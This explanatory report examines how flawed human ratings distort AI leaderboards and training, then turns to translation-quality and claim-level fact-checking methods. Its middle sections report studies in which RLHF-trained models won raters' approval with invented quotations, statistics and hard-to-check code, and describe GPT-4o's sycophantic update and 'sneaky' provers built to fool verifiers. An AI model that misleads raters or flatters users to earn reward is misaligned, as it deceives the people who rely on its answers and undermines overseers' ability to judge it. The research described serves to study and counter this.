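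The corrected ranking is therefore most useful alongside the uncorrected one. A model that keeps its place in both probably doesn't owe it to length or formatting. If a model drops twelve places, as Grok-2-mini did, its original position depended on features that correlate with length and formatting. The drop doesn't show whether voters were wrong to reward those features.

Separating the effect of style from that of content would take an experiment that changes the style and leaves the content alone. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of this kind. The laboratory studies come close, but a cautious instruction also produced shorter answers with fewer claims, and a 50-word answer has less room for useful advice than a 100-word one. A cleaner design would have an editor add headings to an answer, or remove its hedges, without changing the claims, and then show each version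 to a random half of the raters.

Another option is to measure accuracy directly instead of inferring it from votes. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) records that on 14 July 2026 the site began to rank models by the factual accuracy of their responses as well as by human preference. The usefulness of such a ranking depends on who or what checks the responses, since crowd workers with a separate scale for accuracy still missed major errors. Long answers are easier to check one claim at a time.

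Sixteen days later Arena introduced AutoEvals, which rank models using reward models built on millions of its users' preferences. AutoEvals can score a new model before any visitor has voted on it. But length, tone and formatting influenced those users' votes, so the automatic scores will reward the same features unless the developers correct for this.

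## What happens when a model is trained on flawed ratings

A leaderboard that favours long or confident answers misleads the people who consult it. Training a model on the votes behind that leaderboard changes the model itself, so later raters have to judge answers that training has fitted to earlier raters' weaknesses.

### How training finds a shared mistake

Suppose raters tend to approve of arguments that cite a precise statistic, and rarely check the number. A reward model trained on their ratings learns to give extra points for precise statistics, because that helps it predict their choices. Random errors in the ratings have little effect on the reward model because they mostly average out.

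The language model then writes a batch of answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A few answers in the first batch may contain an invented statistic. Because these answers score well, later batches contain more like them, even if nobody intended it. The algorithm receives only the score, which can be high because an answer is correct or because it sounds impressive.

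Rating errors that are rare among all of a model's answers can be common among the highest-rated ones. Suppose 70% of a model's answers are obviously wrong and get a rating of 3 out of 10, 29% are correct and get 8, and 1% are wrong but impress raters, who give them 9. A developer generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest rating. That answer has an inflated rating if at least one of the n is wrong but impressive, and the chance of this is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

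| Answers to choose from | Winner is correct | Winner's rating is inflated | Average rating of winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 1% | 4.5 |
| 10 | 88% | 10% | 8.0 |
| 100 | 37% | 63% | 8.6 |
| 1,000 | about 0% | about 100% | 9.0 |

Choosing the highest-rated of ten answers works very well, but the highest-rated of a hundred is usually wrong, even though its rating is higher. A developer who watched only the ratings would see steady improvement throughout the table. RLHF has a similar effect, although it doesn't literally pick one answer from a thousand, and more training acts like choosing from more answers. Developers usually limit this effect by adding a penalty for drifting far from the original model.

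Training can exploit the reward model's errors about what raters like, or the raters' own errors about what is correct. Exploiting the reward model's errors may produce output that people reject when they see it, such as a barely readable summary. When training exploits the raters' errors, people approve the result. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training leads to output that raters wrongly approve.

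### Raters before and after training

They chose two tasks with known answers that are hard to check in a few minutes. QuALITY is a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens. The model chose one of two answers and argued for it. Then 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was right. APPS is a set of programming problems. The model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, during which they could write and run their own tests.

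The models, Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming, were small even at the time. For reading, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and one on people's verdicts on similar arguments. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a third, so they imitated what raters do. Raters in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests. This reward correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as strongly as raters' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

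Raters then judged answers to 250 questions per task, from before and after training, without knowing which version had written them.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Raters' accuracy | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 59.2% → 51.8% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 57.1% → 41.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
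| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 68.7% → 54.3% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose, although the models were barely more accurate. The last column shows the false-positive rate on the questions that both versions got wrong, about 100 per task, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the increase. In the second row, raters did worse than chance, partly because the researchers counted "not sure" as disagreement with the model.

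Careless rating doesn't explain the result either. Raters used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540). Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setting, made more errors after the model was trained, so the result doesn't come from a few gullible people.

The raters' comments help explain why they accepted wrong answers. Before training, the reading model often contradicted itself or offered irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, it argued consistently for the wrong answer and supported it with invented quotations and figures. One rater accepted a fabricated passage because "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The trained programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters stopped trying to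 follow it and relied on tests. One program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, and its clearer layout let the rater find the fault.

None of this shows that the models intended to deceive anyone. Wen and colleagues call the sophistry "unintended" because the developers had not asked for misleading answers. The experiment measured outputs and verdicts, and training can produce both without the model having any goal, because it makes whatever earns reward more common. The researchers also tried a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity. Probes had been almost perfect at detecting flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately sabotaged. This one did little better than chance on the RLHF-trained model, which leaves open whether that model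 intended to deceive.

### How realistic was the training?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report problems in this work's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). During training, the reward models for the reading task never received the passage. The language model received only the first few hundred tokens of it, which GPT-4o judged insufficient to determine the answer in 86 to 88% of cases. The language model therefore usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward models couldn't have recognised it, so training could improve little except persuasiveness.

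Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Arena-based reward model, but gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they withheld the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy remained close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the passage.

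They did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how well raters would have judged the retrained model. They also did not retrain the programming model, although they found that about a third of its problem descriptions had been cut short. They report that Wen's team called the restrictions deliberate, since hurried people can't consult a long text either. Much real rating does happen that way, but the original paper never mentioned the restrictions and presented the setup as standard RLHF.

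The experiment is therefore good evidence of what happens when rewards don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but weak evidence of how often ordinary training is that bad. Consistent with this, when Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness in a control, the models became more accurate and the false-positive rate rose far less. In a rating task, giving raters access to the source material helps them judge and makes being right an easier way for the model to earn reward.

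### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval has gone wrong in real products, but they distinguish hired raters from users who rate the replies they receive. The GPT-4o case involved users. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model that powered ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous". A model that wins approval by flattering people or agreeing with them when it should not is usually called sycophantic. A fuller account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), added that the model had also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

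OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that these changes had together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It said user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable replies.

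The checks before release gave conflicting results. Automated evaluations and A/B tests looked good. In the A/B tests, OpenAI gave a small share of users the new version and compared it with the old one using their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they worried mostly about its tone and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' response more weight than the testers' concerns and released the version, a decision it later called wrong.

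OpenAI published no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs signal, so it is uncertain how much the signal contributed to the problem. Whatever the cause, the review was flawed because its A/B tests measured much the same kind of approval that the new signal had rewarded. A model that had become better at winning approval would naturally pass them. The expert testers applied a different standard, but the company overruled them.

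OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to treating behaviour problems, such as those involving deception or personality, as reasons to block a release even when A/B results are good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early, and revise how it collects feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily.

### How much do ratings reward agreement?

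Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had already looked for the source of such behaviour in rating data. They first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

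They then took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset of human preferences. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's stated views, and they used a regression to estimate how much each feature affected the rater's choice. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user consistently had one of the largest effects, though not always the largest. Truthfulness also helped an answer win.

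These raters did not simply prefer flattery, and training on their choices had mixed results. When Sharma and colleagues used the reward model behind Claude 2 to select answers more and more strictly, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They also ran the same reward model with an added opening dialogue in which the user explicitly asks for the truth. Selecting with that version gave more truthful answers, so the reward model could identify truthful answers but had scored some of them too low to be selected without the added dialogue.

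Recent work has narrowed the claim further. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three preference datasets, including one from Chatbot Arena, using a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The paper also cites two 2026 studies by Cheng and colleagues. One found slightly more social sycophancy in preferred answers across four datasets, and the other found that people can prefer and trust sycophantic advice about their relationships with others.

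Agreeing with someone who is right is good judgement, and the earlier, cruder measure probably counted some of it as bias. But a small average effect is not entirely reassuring, because in the example of the three kinds of answer, raters misjudged only 1% of answers and strong selection still favoured those answers.

### Don't neural networks tolerate bad labels?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so a system that learns perfectly from their feedback also learns the errors. He concluded that if the system then perfectly maximised its ratings, it would kill the people who gave them.

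Neural networks can learn well even when many of their training labels are wrong. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and added 100 randomly labelled examples for each correctly labelled one. The networks still identified more than 90% of new digits correctly. This might suggest that biased ratings would reduce a model's performance only slightly.

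The networks still learned because the correct digit remained the most common label. A hundred random labels spread over ten digits give each digit about ten, including the correct one, and the clean label brings the correct digit to about eleven. A network with enough data can detect the difference. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version. If wrong labels are spread evenly over K categories, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as data grows, provided that fewer than (K − 1)/K of the labels are wrong. For ten digits the limit is 90%, and in Rolnick's experiment about 89% were wrong.

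Both results concern errors that leave the correct label more common than any other. Rolnick and colleagues found that networks also tolerated errors that favoured easily confused categories, so a bias towards particular wrong labels doesn't by itself prevent learning. But a preference judgement has only two options, so the correct one loses its majority once half the answers are wrong, and errors that raters share can exceed that limit on particular kinds of question. In the Linda problem, 85% of students chose the wrong statement. A network trained on such answers would learn the wrong choice, and more data would make it learn that choice more reliably.

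A second difference matters even when errors are rare. Rolnick's team tested their networks on ordinary digits and did not search for the images that would mislead them most, whereas RLHF searches for the outputs that its reward model scores highest.

The label-noise results therefore apply to random error. Yudkowsky's premise concerns errors that raters share, and the evidence on sycophancy supports it. But his conclusion also requires the much stronger assumptions of perfect learning and perfect maximisation. In practice, developers stop training early, penalise drift and combine several reward signals, and GPT-4o's users noticed its sycophancy within days.

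### Training a model to write what a weak checker can follow

If raters can't reliably check a model's answers, developers can also train the model to write answers that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a strong model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, the prover, to solve school maths problems in a way that a much weaker model, the verifier, could check. The verifier stood in for a human rater and had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute.

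Ideally, the prover's solutions would all be correct and the verifier would accept them (completeness), while no prover of the same kind could get a wrong solution accepted (soundness). The researchers trained both in rounds. They first trained the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, then trained the prover, which they randomly instructed to be helpful or sneaky. The prover earned reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when helpful and incorrect ones when sneaky. In the next round, the verifier's training data included the sneaky solutions, so the old tricks stopped working and the prover had to find new ones. Optimisation in RLHF exposes the checker's mistakes by accident, whereas this method exposes them deliberately and then corrects them.

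Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only to reach correct answers, with no human ratings in the reward. It became very accurate, but it solved each problem in several ways at once, and its text grew long and eventually unintelligible. Removing human error from the reward therefore doesn't guarantee answers that people can check.

In the human test in OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), 75 raters made 15,983 judgements, with 45 seconds per solution and no calculator or scratch paper. They made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the prover trained only for correctness as on less optimised ones. The helpful prover solved substantially more problems by the end of training, and raters still judged its solutions as accurately as they had judged the starting model's.

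The helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained for correctness alone, a loss known as the legibility tax. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute made training unstable, and one with as much compute as the prover did not become harder to fool from round to round. In both cases the solutions were hard to read.

Sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch in later rounds, which would make them useful for training systems that look for errors. This finding is less certain because it comes from a pilot with ten raters, who saw the rounds in order over a month. Practice or fatigue may therefore have affected their accuracy.

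Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overestimated the tax, because their model had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) separates these jobs by training one model to solve problems and a second "translator" model to turn the solutions into a form that a weaker system can check. A harder limit is that the original method needs training problems with known answers, which are plentiful in school maths but scarce in the fuzzy tasks on which raters are least reliable.

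## Machine translation: replacing an overall score with marked errors

A sentence has many good translations, so raters cannot grade a machine translation against a single right answer. They can, however, compare it with the source text. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has relied on such comparisons since 2006. Each year developers translate the same texts, and the organisers collect human ratings of the translations.

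From 2017, WMT mainly used direct assessment. A rater reads one translation and sets a slider between 0 and 100, without giving reasons. A system's score is the average rating across all its translations. The raters were often crowd workers, and they usually saw single sentences in random order, without the surrounding article.

In 2018 Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft used direct assessment to compare machine and professional translations of Chinese news into English. Bilingual crowd workers' average scores for the two did not differ significantly, and the researchers announced that the machine had reached "human parity". But a study can fail to detect a difference that exists, so this result did not establish that the translations were equally good. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that the research supporting crowd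 rating had used older translation systems. Newer systems produced more fluent text, which made their errors harder to notice.

### Single sentences and whole articles

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, had professional translators judge the same human and machine translations that Microsoft had compared. Raters saw the two versions side by side and chose the better one or called a tie. Some saw the Chinese source and judged which version conveyed its meaning better, while others saw only the English and judged which read better. Each rater judged both single sentences and whole articles, which averaged eight sentences.

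| What raters judged | Preferred the human version | Preferred the machine version | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning, single sentences | 41% | 50% | 9% |
| Meaning, whole articles | 52% | 37% | 11% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 51% | 32% | 17% |
| Fluency, whole articles | 50% | 22% | 28% |

Even professionals showed no significant preference between the human and machine translations when judging the meaning of single sentences, but they preferred the human version once they could read the whole article. In one six-sentence article, the human translator consistently called an app "WeChat Move the Car". The machine translated each sentence separately and rendered the name as "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater who sees only one of those sentences can't notice that the name changes.

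The experiment was small, with four raters judging the meaning of the articles and only two raters' judgements of single sentences left after exclusions. Agreement was low, between 0.13 and 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Läubli and colleagues also assumed that professional translation was still better, so the shift towards the human version can't by itself prove that reading whole articles makes ratings more valid. The inconsistent app name is stronger evidence because any reader can confirm the mistake.

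### How marked errors become a score

Error marking makes that kind of confirmation part of the task. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) adapted Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a catalogue of translation errors developed in European research projects. The rater highlights each error, assigns it a category and grades its severity.

The main categories are accuracy (such as mistranslated, missing or added content), fluency (such as grammar, spelling and punctuation), terminology, style, and local conventions for things like dates and names. A major error may mislead or confuse the reader, often by changing the meaning. A minor error is noticeable but wouldn't mislead anyone, and a neutral mark is for a matter of taste.

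A major error adds 5 points to the score, a minor one 1 point, a minor punctuation error 0.1, and a neutral mark 0. Raters mark at most the five worst errors in a segment, which is one or more sentences. If a segment is too garbled for them to pick out separate errors, they mark the whole segment as a "non-translation", which adds 25 points. Scores therefore run from 0, the best, to 25.

Take the German sentence "Die Apotheke bleibt am Montag geschlossen, weil das Dach repariert wird", which means that the pharmacy will be closed on Monday because the roof is being repaired. Suppose a machine writes "The bakery stays closed on Monday, because one repairs the roof." A rater might mark three errors:

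| Marked text | Category | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bakery" | Accuracy: mistranslation | Major | 5 |
| "one repairs the roof" | Style: awkward | Minor | 1 |
| The comma before "because" | Fluency: punctuation | Minor | 0.1 |

The total is 6.1. If a second rater agrees and a third treats the awkward phrase as a matter of taste, the scores are 6.1, 6.1 and 5.1, and the sentence gets the average, about 5.8. The weights limit how far good style can make up for a wrong fact. A graceful sentence that said "bakery" would get 5 penalty points, while the clumsy one would get only 1.1 if it had said "pharmacy".

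Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best balanced stable rankings with clear differences between systems. They did not derive these weights from the harm that errors do to readers, so someone translating medicine labels might reasonably want a much higher weight.

### The 2020 systems, rated again

They applied the method to translations from WMT 2020, from English into German and from Chinese into English. Each set contained ten versions, some by humans and some by machines. One of the three human versions in German was a paraphrase, in which linguists had reworded an existing translation as much as possible. Six professional translators marked errors for each language pair, and three of them rated each segment.

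For comparison, a crowd and a separate group of professionals rated the same translations on a scale from 0 to 6. The table shows how selected versions ranked under each method, with the average error points in brackets.

| Version | Original WMT ratings | Crowd, 0–6 scale | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Professionals, marked errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German: human B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (0.75) |
| German: human A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 (0.91) |
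| German: human paraphrase | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 (1.41) |
| German: Tohoku (machine) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 (2.02) |
| German: OPPO (machine) | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 (2.25) |
| English: human A | not rated | 2 | 1 | 1 (3.43) |
| English: human B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 (3.62) |
| English: VolcTrans (machine) | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 (5.03) |
| English: THUNLP (machine) | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 (5.34) |

In the original WMT ratings, human B ranked last among the nine scored English versions. When ranked by marked errors, it came second, well ahead of every machine translation. The German paraphrase rose from last to third. Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowd workers favour literal translations because they are easy to check against the source, whereas professionals can recognise a free translation as correct.

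The marked errors also showed how machine and human translations differed. In German, the machine translations lost about four times as many points for mistranslation as the two ordinary human translations. But the human translations lost more points for adding content not in the source, apparently because the translators sometimes gave up a little accuracy to make a sentence flow.

### Experts, context or error marking?

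Unlike the 2018 parity test, the 2021 ratings used professional raters who could see the whole document and marked errors. These three changes did not contribute equally to the difference in results.

In the experiment by Läubli and colleagues, document context affected how professionals judged the same pair of translators. Document context cannot explain the reversal of the WMT 2020 ranking, because raters in both the original WMT evaluation and the new study could see the surrounding document.

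Expertise explains most of that reversal. The crowd and the professionals used the same 0–6 scale with the same context, but for English the crowd ranked a machine first, while the professionals ranked both humans above every machine. For German, the best human version led the best machine by 0.20 points with the crowd and 1.21 with the professionals. The professionals gave three ratings per segment and the crowd gave one, but extra ratings probably wouldn't widen an average gap sixfold.

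Another weakness of the original English ratings was that WMT's crowd workers compared the translations with a human translation instead of the Chinese source, so they could mistake a legitimate difference in wording for an error.

When professionals did the rating, marking errors instead of giving 0–6 scores barely changed the ranking. For German, two machines swapped sixth and seventh place, and for English, the only change was that a tie disappeared. Freitag and colleagues argue that marking makes the gap between humans and machines more visible and separates similar systems better. But the error scale is longer, so larger gaps are expected. For English, the gap between the best human and the best machine was 69% of the distance between the best and worst versions on the 0–6 scale, and 66% with marked errors. Marking may still detect small differences more reliably, but this comparison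 doesn't show that.

The advantage of marking errors is clearer for individual translations, where the two professional methods correlated at only about 0.5. Another translator can't tell from a score of 3 out of 6 what was wrong with a sentence, but can check a highlighted word such as "bakery". That makes a shared bias easier to discover, and the same reasoning supports checking a long answer one claim at a time.

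Automatic quality measures provide a partial outside test. When Freitag and colleagues compared only machines, these measures agreed better on average with the marked errors than with WMT's ratings. The agreement fell sharply when the comparison included human translations, so the measures support the new ranking among the machines but not the ranking of humans above them.

### A cheaper version: Error Span Annotation

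MQM is expensive. Freitag and colleagues estimated that a ranking close to their full results would take about 950 segment ratings per system for German and 3,700 for English. Trained MQM raters can also cost twice as much as other bilingual raters, and for some languages none are available.

*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) proposed a compromise called ESA. Raters highlight errors and label them major or minor, but don't classify them by type. They then score the segment from 0 to 100 with their marks still visible, and that score determines the ranking. Marking errors makes raters look for faults before they form an overall impression, as did the list of errors that Hosking and colleagues used.

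The test of ESA covered 13 translations from English into German, 12 by machines and one by a human. Two groups of bilingual raters or translators used ESA, and ten experienced MQM raters used MQM. The typical ESA rater took 34 seconds per segment, and the typical MQM rater took 49. The MQM raters also earned twice as much per hour, so ESA cost about a third as much per segment. Each method put about 95% of the 78 pairs of translations in the same order as an earlier, high-quality MQM campaign.

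Agreement also looked better with ESA, though not on every measure. The two ESA groups' scores correlated at 0.48, compared with 0.28 between the new MQM ratings and those from the earlier campaign. That comparison is tilted towards ESA because the earlier MQM raters had used different software and seen the translations in a different order. When the same people repeated their ratings two months later, their new scores correlated with their earlier ones at 0.40 for ESA and 0.19 for MQM. On a measure based on rank order, MQM scored higher, at 0.21 compared with 0.15 for ESA.

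Kocmi and colleagues also planted obvious errors by replacing part of a translation with random words. ESA raters gave the damaged version a lower score 86% of the time but highlighted the error only 56% of the time. MQM raters lowered the score 78% of the time and highlighted the error 76% of the time. Some ESA raters therefore lowered the score without marking the error, which makes ESA better suited to ranking systems than to listing their errors.

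### Where error marks are unreliable

Raters who agree about which system is better often disagree about the specific errors. When MQM raters in the same study repeated their work, only 29% of the errors overlapped at all with an earlier mark by the same person, and only 17% also had the same severity. A rater might highlight one wrong word the first time and the whole phrase around it the second, or change the rating from misleading to awkward.

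Groups of annotators also differ in strictness. Those in the earlier MQM campaign marked 3.37 errors per segment, while those in the new one marked 0.53 in the same translations. The rankings were still similar, because the difference in strictness largely cancelled out, as it did when the Arena's voters became harsher. But the error scores from the two campaigns can't be compared directly, even though both used MQM.

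Adding up errors penalizes longer passages, because a 200-word passage will usually contain more errors than a 100-word passage of the same quality. It can also count one mistake more than once. One system translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" with a German verb for entering data, which also made the auxiliary verb wrong. The rater marked both words but still gave the sentence 70 out of 100.

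In both ESA groups, the raters' own final scores agreed more closely with the earlier MQM scores than totals calculated from their error marks did (0.250 against 0.236 in one group, 0.227 against 0.170 in the other). An overall judgement can take account of length, repetition and how the errors combine, provided the rater has looked for errors first.

### WMT in 2025 and 2026

WMT adopted ESA in 2024 (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). In 2025, it used professional raters, whole documents and deliberately difficult texts. Raters used ESA for most language pairs and MQM for two (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*).

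Human translations reached the top group in only 6 of 15 language pairs. The ratings could not reliably separate the members of that group. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall. The objections to the 2018 parity claim don't apply here, since these raters were professionals who saw the documents and marked errors. But WMT compared the systems with particular human translations, and human translators vary. In the 2021 study, the three human German translations ranged from 0.75 to 1.41 error points.

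Automatic scores ranked the system Shy-hunyuan-MT first in all but one language pair, but human raters ranked it considerably lower. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), the organisers had warned that automatic scores might favour systems that use similar scores to choose among several candidate translations. The same selection effect makes a reward model unreliable after heavy training against it.

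WMT's human raters also miss many errors. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) had highly skilled professionals look for errors in translations that WMT's ESA raters had already marked. The professionals found 90% of the errors the WMT raters had found, but the WMT raters had found only 21% of the errors the professionals found. The missed errors would change the ranking if machines make more or fewer of them than human translators do.

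WMT (2026) planned to have raters compare several translations side by side in 2026. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) had tested this with professional translators on ten Japanese versions of English texts, one of them by a human. Raters marked errors and scored each version from 0 to 100 in steps of 5, with a description for each range. With three versions on the screen instead of one, the time per segment fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, partly because raters read the source only once. The average disagreement between two raters fell from 20 points to 17.

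Side-by-side rating made the raters faster and more consistent but not more thorough. They marked 1.5 errors per segment instead of 1.9. Showing a translation beside stronger ones lowered its score by about half a point, which matters little if the program chooses at random which translations appear together. The human translation scored below Gemini 2.5 Pro and another system, Algharb, in every version of the test. It came fifth when raters saw one translation at a time and third when they saw three or four.

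The 2026 design covers all submitted systems, but WMT planned to sample weaker ones less and less, which leaves more ratings for the closely matched systems at the top. Where reference translations exist in 2026, WMT describes them as machine translations that people have edited or that software has selected and reviewed, so they are no longer independent human work.

### Language models as error markers

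Language models can now mark errors too, and they are trained on human marks and tested against them. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, by Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, describes Google's GemSpanEval, a model trained on WMT data to predict the location, severity and category of each error.

Models' agreement with people comes fairly close to people's agreement with each other, which isn't high. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compared marks by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when one marker marks an error the other doesn't. Two rounds of human marking scored 0.51 against each other, while the four models scored 0.39 to 0.44 against human marking. One of them, Qwen3.5-397B, agreed with people about which segments had no errors better than people agreed with each other.

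Such tests are hard to interpret because human raters themselves score low on them. A model may lose points for marking a real error that the raters overlooked. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, two automatic markers, one of them based on the 2024 model GPT-4o, found 33 to 44% of the errors that the skilled professionals had marked, more than WMT's own raters had found. A second group of human ESA raters found 52%. These figures count only the errors found, so a marker can raise its share by highlighting more text.

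Much of this disagreement averages out in rankings of whole systems. Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues report in *CompactQE* that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters can mark MQM errors, and that the models' system-level scores closely track human judgements. A developer can therefore use a small model to tell which of two systems is better, but should be more careful about relying on any single mark.

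Some developers now prefer a model's marks even as training data. Cohere, an AI company, found in preliminary experiments for *North Small Translate* (2026) that training a model on human marks alone barely improved its error detection, possibly because the marks were inconsistent. The company used marks from a strong model instead. Consistent marks are easier to learn from, but a strong model's marks can pass on its systematic errors.

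*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports a pattern that could come from such an error. This model judge gave machine translations that people had edited an average rank of 1.3, compared with 13.3 for translations that people had written from scratch. The edited versions may be more polished, or the model may rank translations higher when they stay close to the structure of the source, as the crowd workers seemed to do when they ranked the German paraphrase low. Only human ratings can distinguish between the two explanations, and the raters would need to be able to recognise a good free translation.

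## Long answers: checking one claim at a time

A rater who checks a chatbot's biography of a stranger has to find evidence for many statements, whereas a translation rater already has the source sentence in view. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found that the biographies ChatGPT wrote at the time contained about 35 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces.

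A single verdict on a long answer leaves out most of what a developer wants to know. If a model gets 90% of its claims right and makes its mistakes independently, only about 2.5% of its 35-claim biographies will contain no error. A model that gets 70% right will almost never write a flawless one, so a rater who fails every biography with an error will fail nearly all of them from both models. A score from 1 to 5 allows for degrees, but each rater must decide how many points to deduct for four errors among 35 claims, and length and tone can influence that decision.

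Claim-level checking splits the text into single statements and compares each with a source. Take this two-sentence biography:

> Marie Curie was a physicist and chemist, born in Warsaw in 1867, who shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with her husband Pierre. She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911 and died in Paris in 1934.

A rater with an encyclopedia article about Curie could check eight claims:

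| Claim | Does the article support it? |
|---|---|
| Curie was a physicist | Yes |
| Curie was a chemist | Yes |
| She was born in Warsaw | Yes |
| She was born in 1867 | Yes |
| She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with her husband Pierre | Yes |
| She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911 | Yes |
| She died in Paris | No, she died in Passy, in the French Alps |
| She died in 1934 | Yes |

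The article supports seven of the eight claims, or 87.5%. The biography would score 50% if the rater judged whole sentences, and would be marked wrong if the rater judged it as a whole. The list of claims also shows where the mistake is. But the score depends on how finely the rater divides the text into claims. The claim about the 1903 prize could become four (she won a Nobel Prize in 1903, it was in physics, Pierre was her husband, he shared it), which would raise the score to 10 out of 11, or 91%.

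### FActScore

Min and colleagues turned this procedure into a standard measure. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, generated a list of claims for each biography, and people corrected the lists, splitting claims in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%. Freelance fact-checkers who had passed a two-hour qualification test then used English Wikipedia to label each claim as supported, not supported or irrelevant. A system's FActScore is the average share of supported claims in its biographies, excluding refusals.

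| System | Claims per biography | FActScore | Agreement between two checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 26 | 42.5% | 96% |
| ChatGPT | 35 | 58.3% | 90% |
| PerplexityAI, which searched the web | 41 | 71.5% | 88% |

These scores are out of date. O'Connor (2025) notes in *Factuality*, a set of lecture slides from autumn 2025, that they are "much higher now". PerplexityAI scored 71.5% in 2023, but the other 28.5% of its claims included irrelevant ones as well as unsupported ones. The irrelevant claims were more numerous, and PerplexityAI had often copied them from search results that had little to do with the person. Without them its score would be about 85%.

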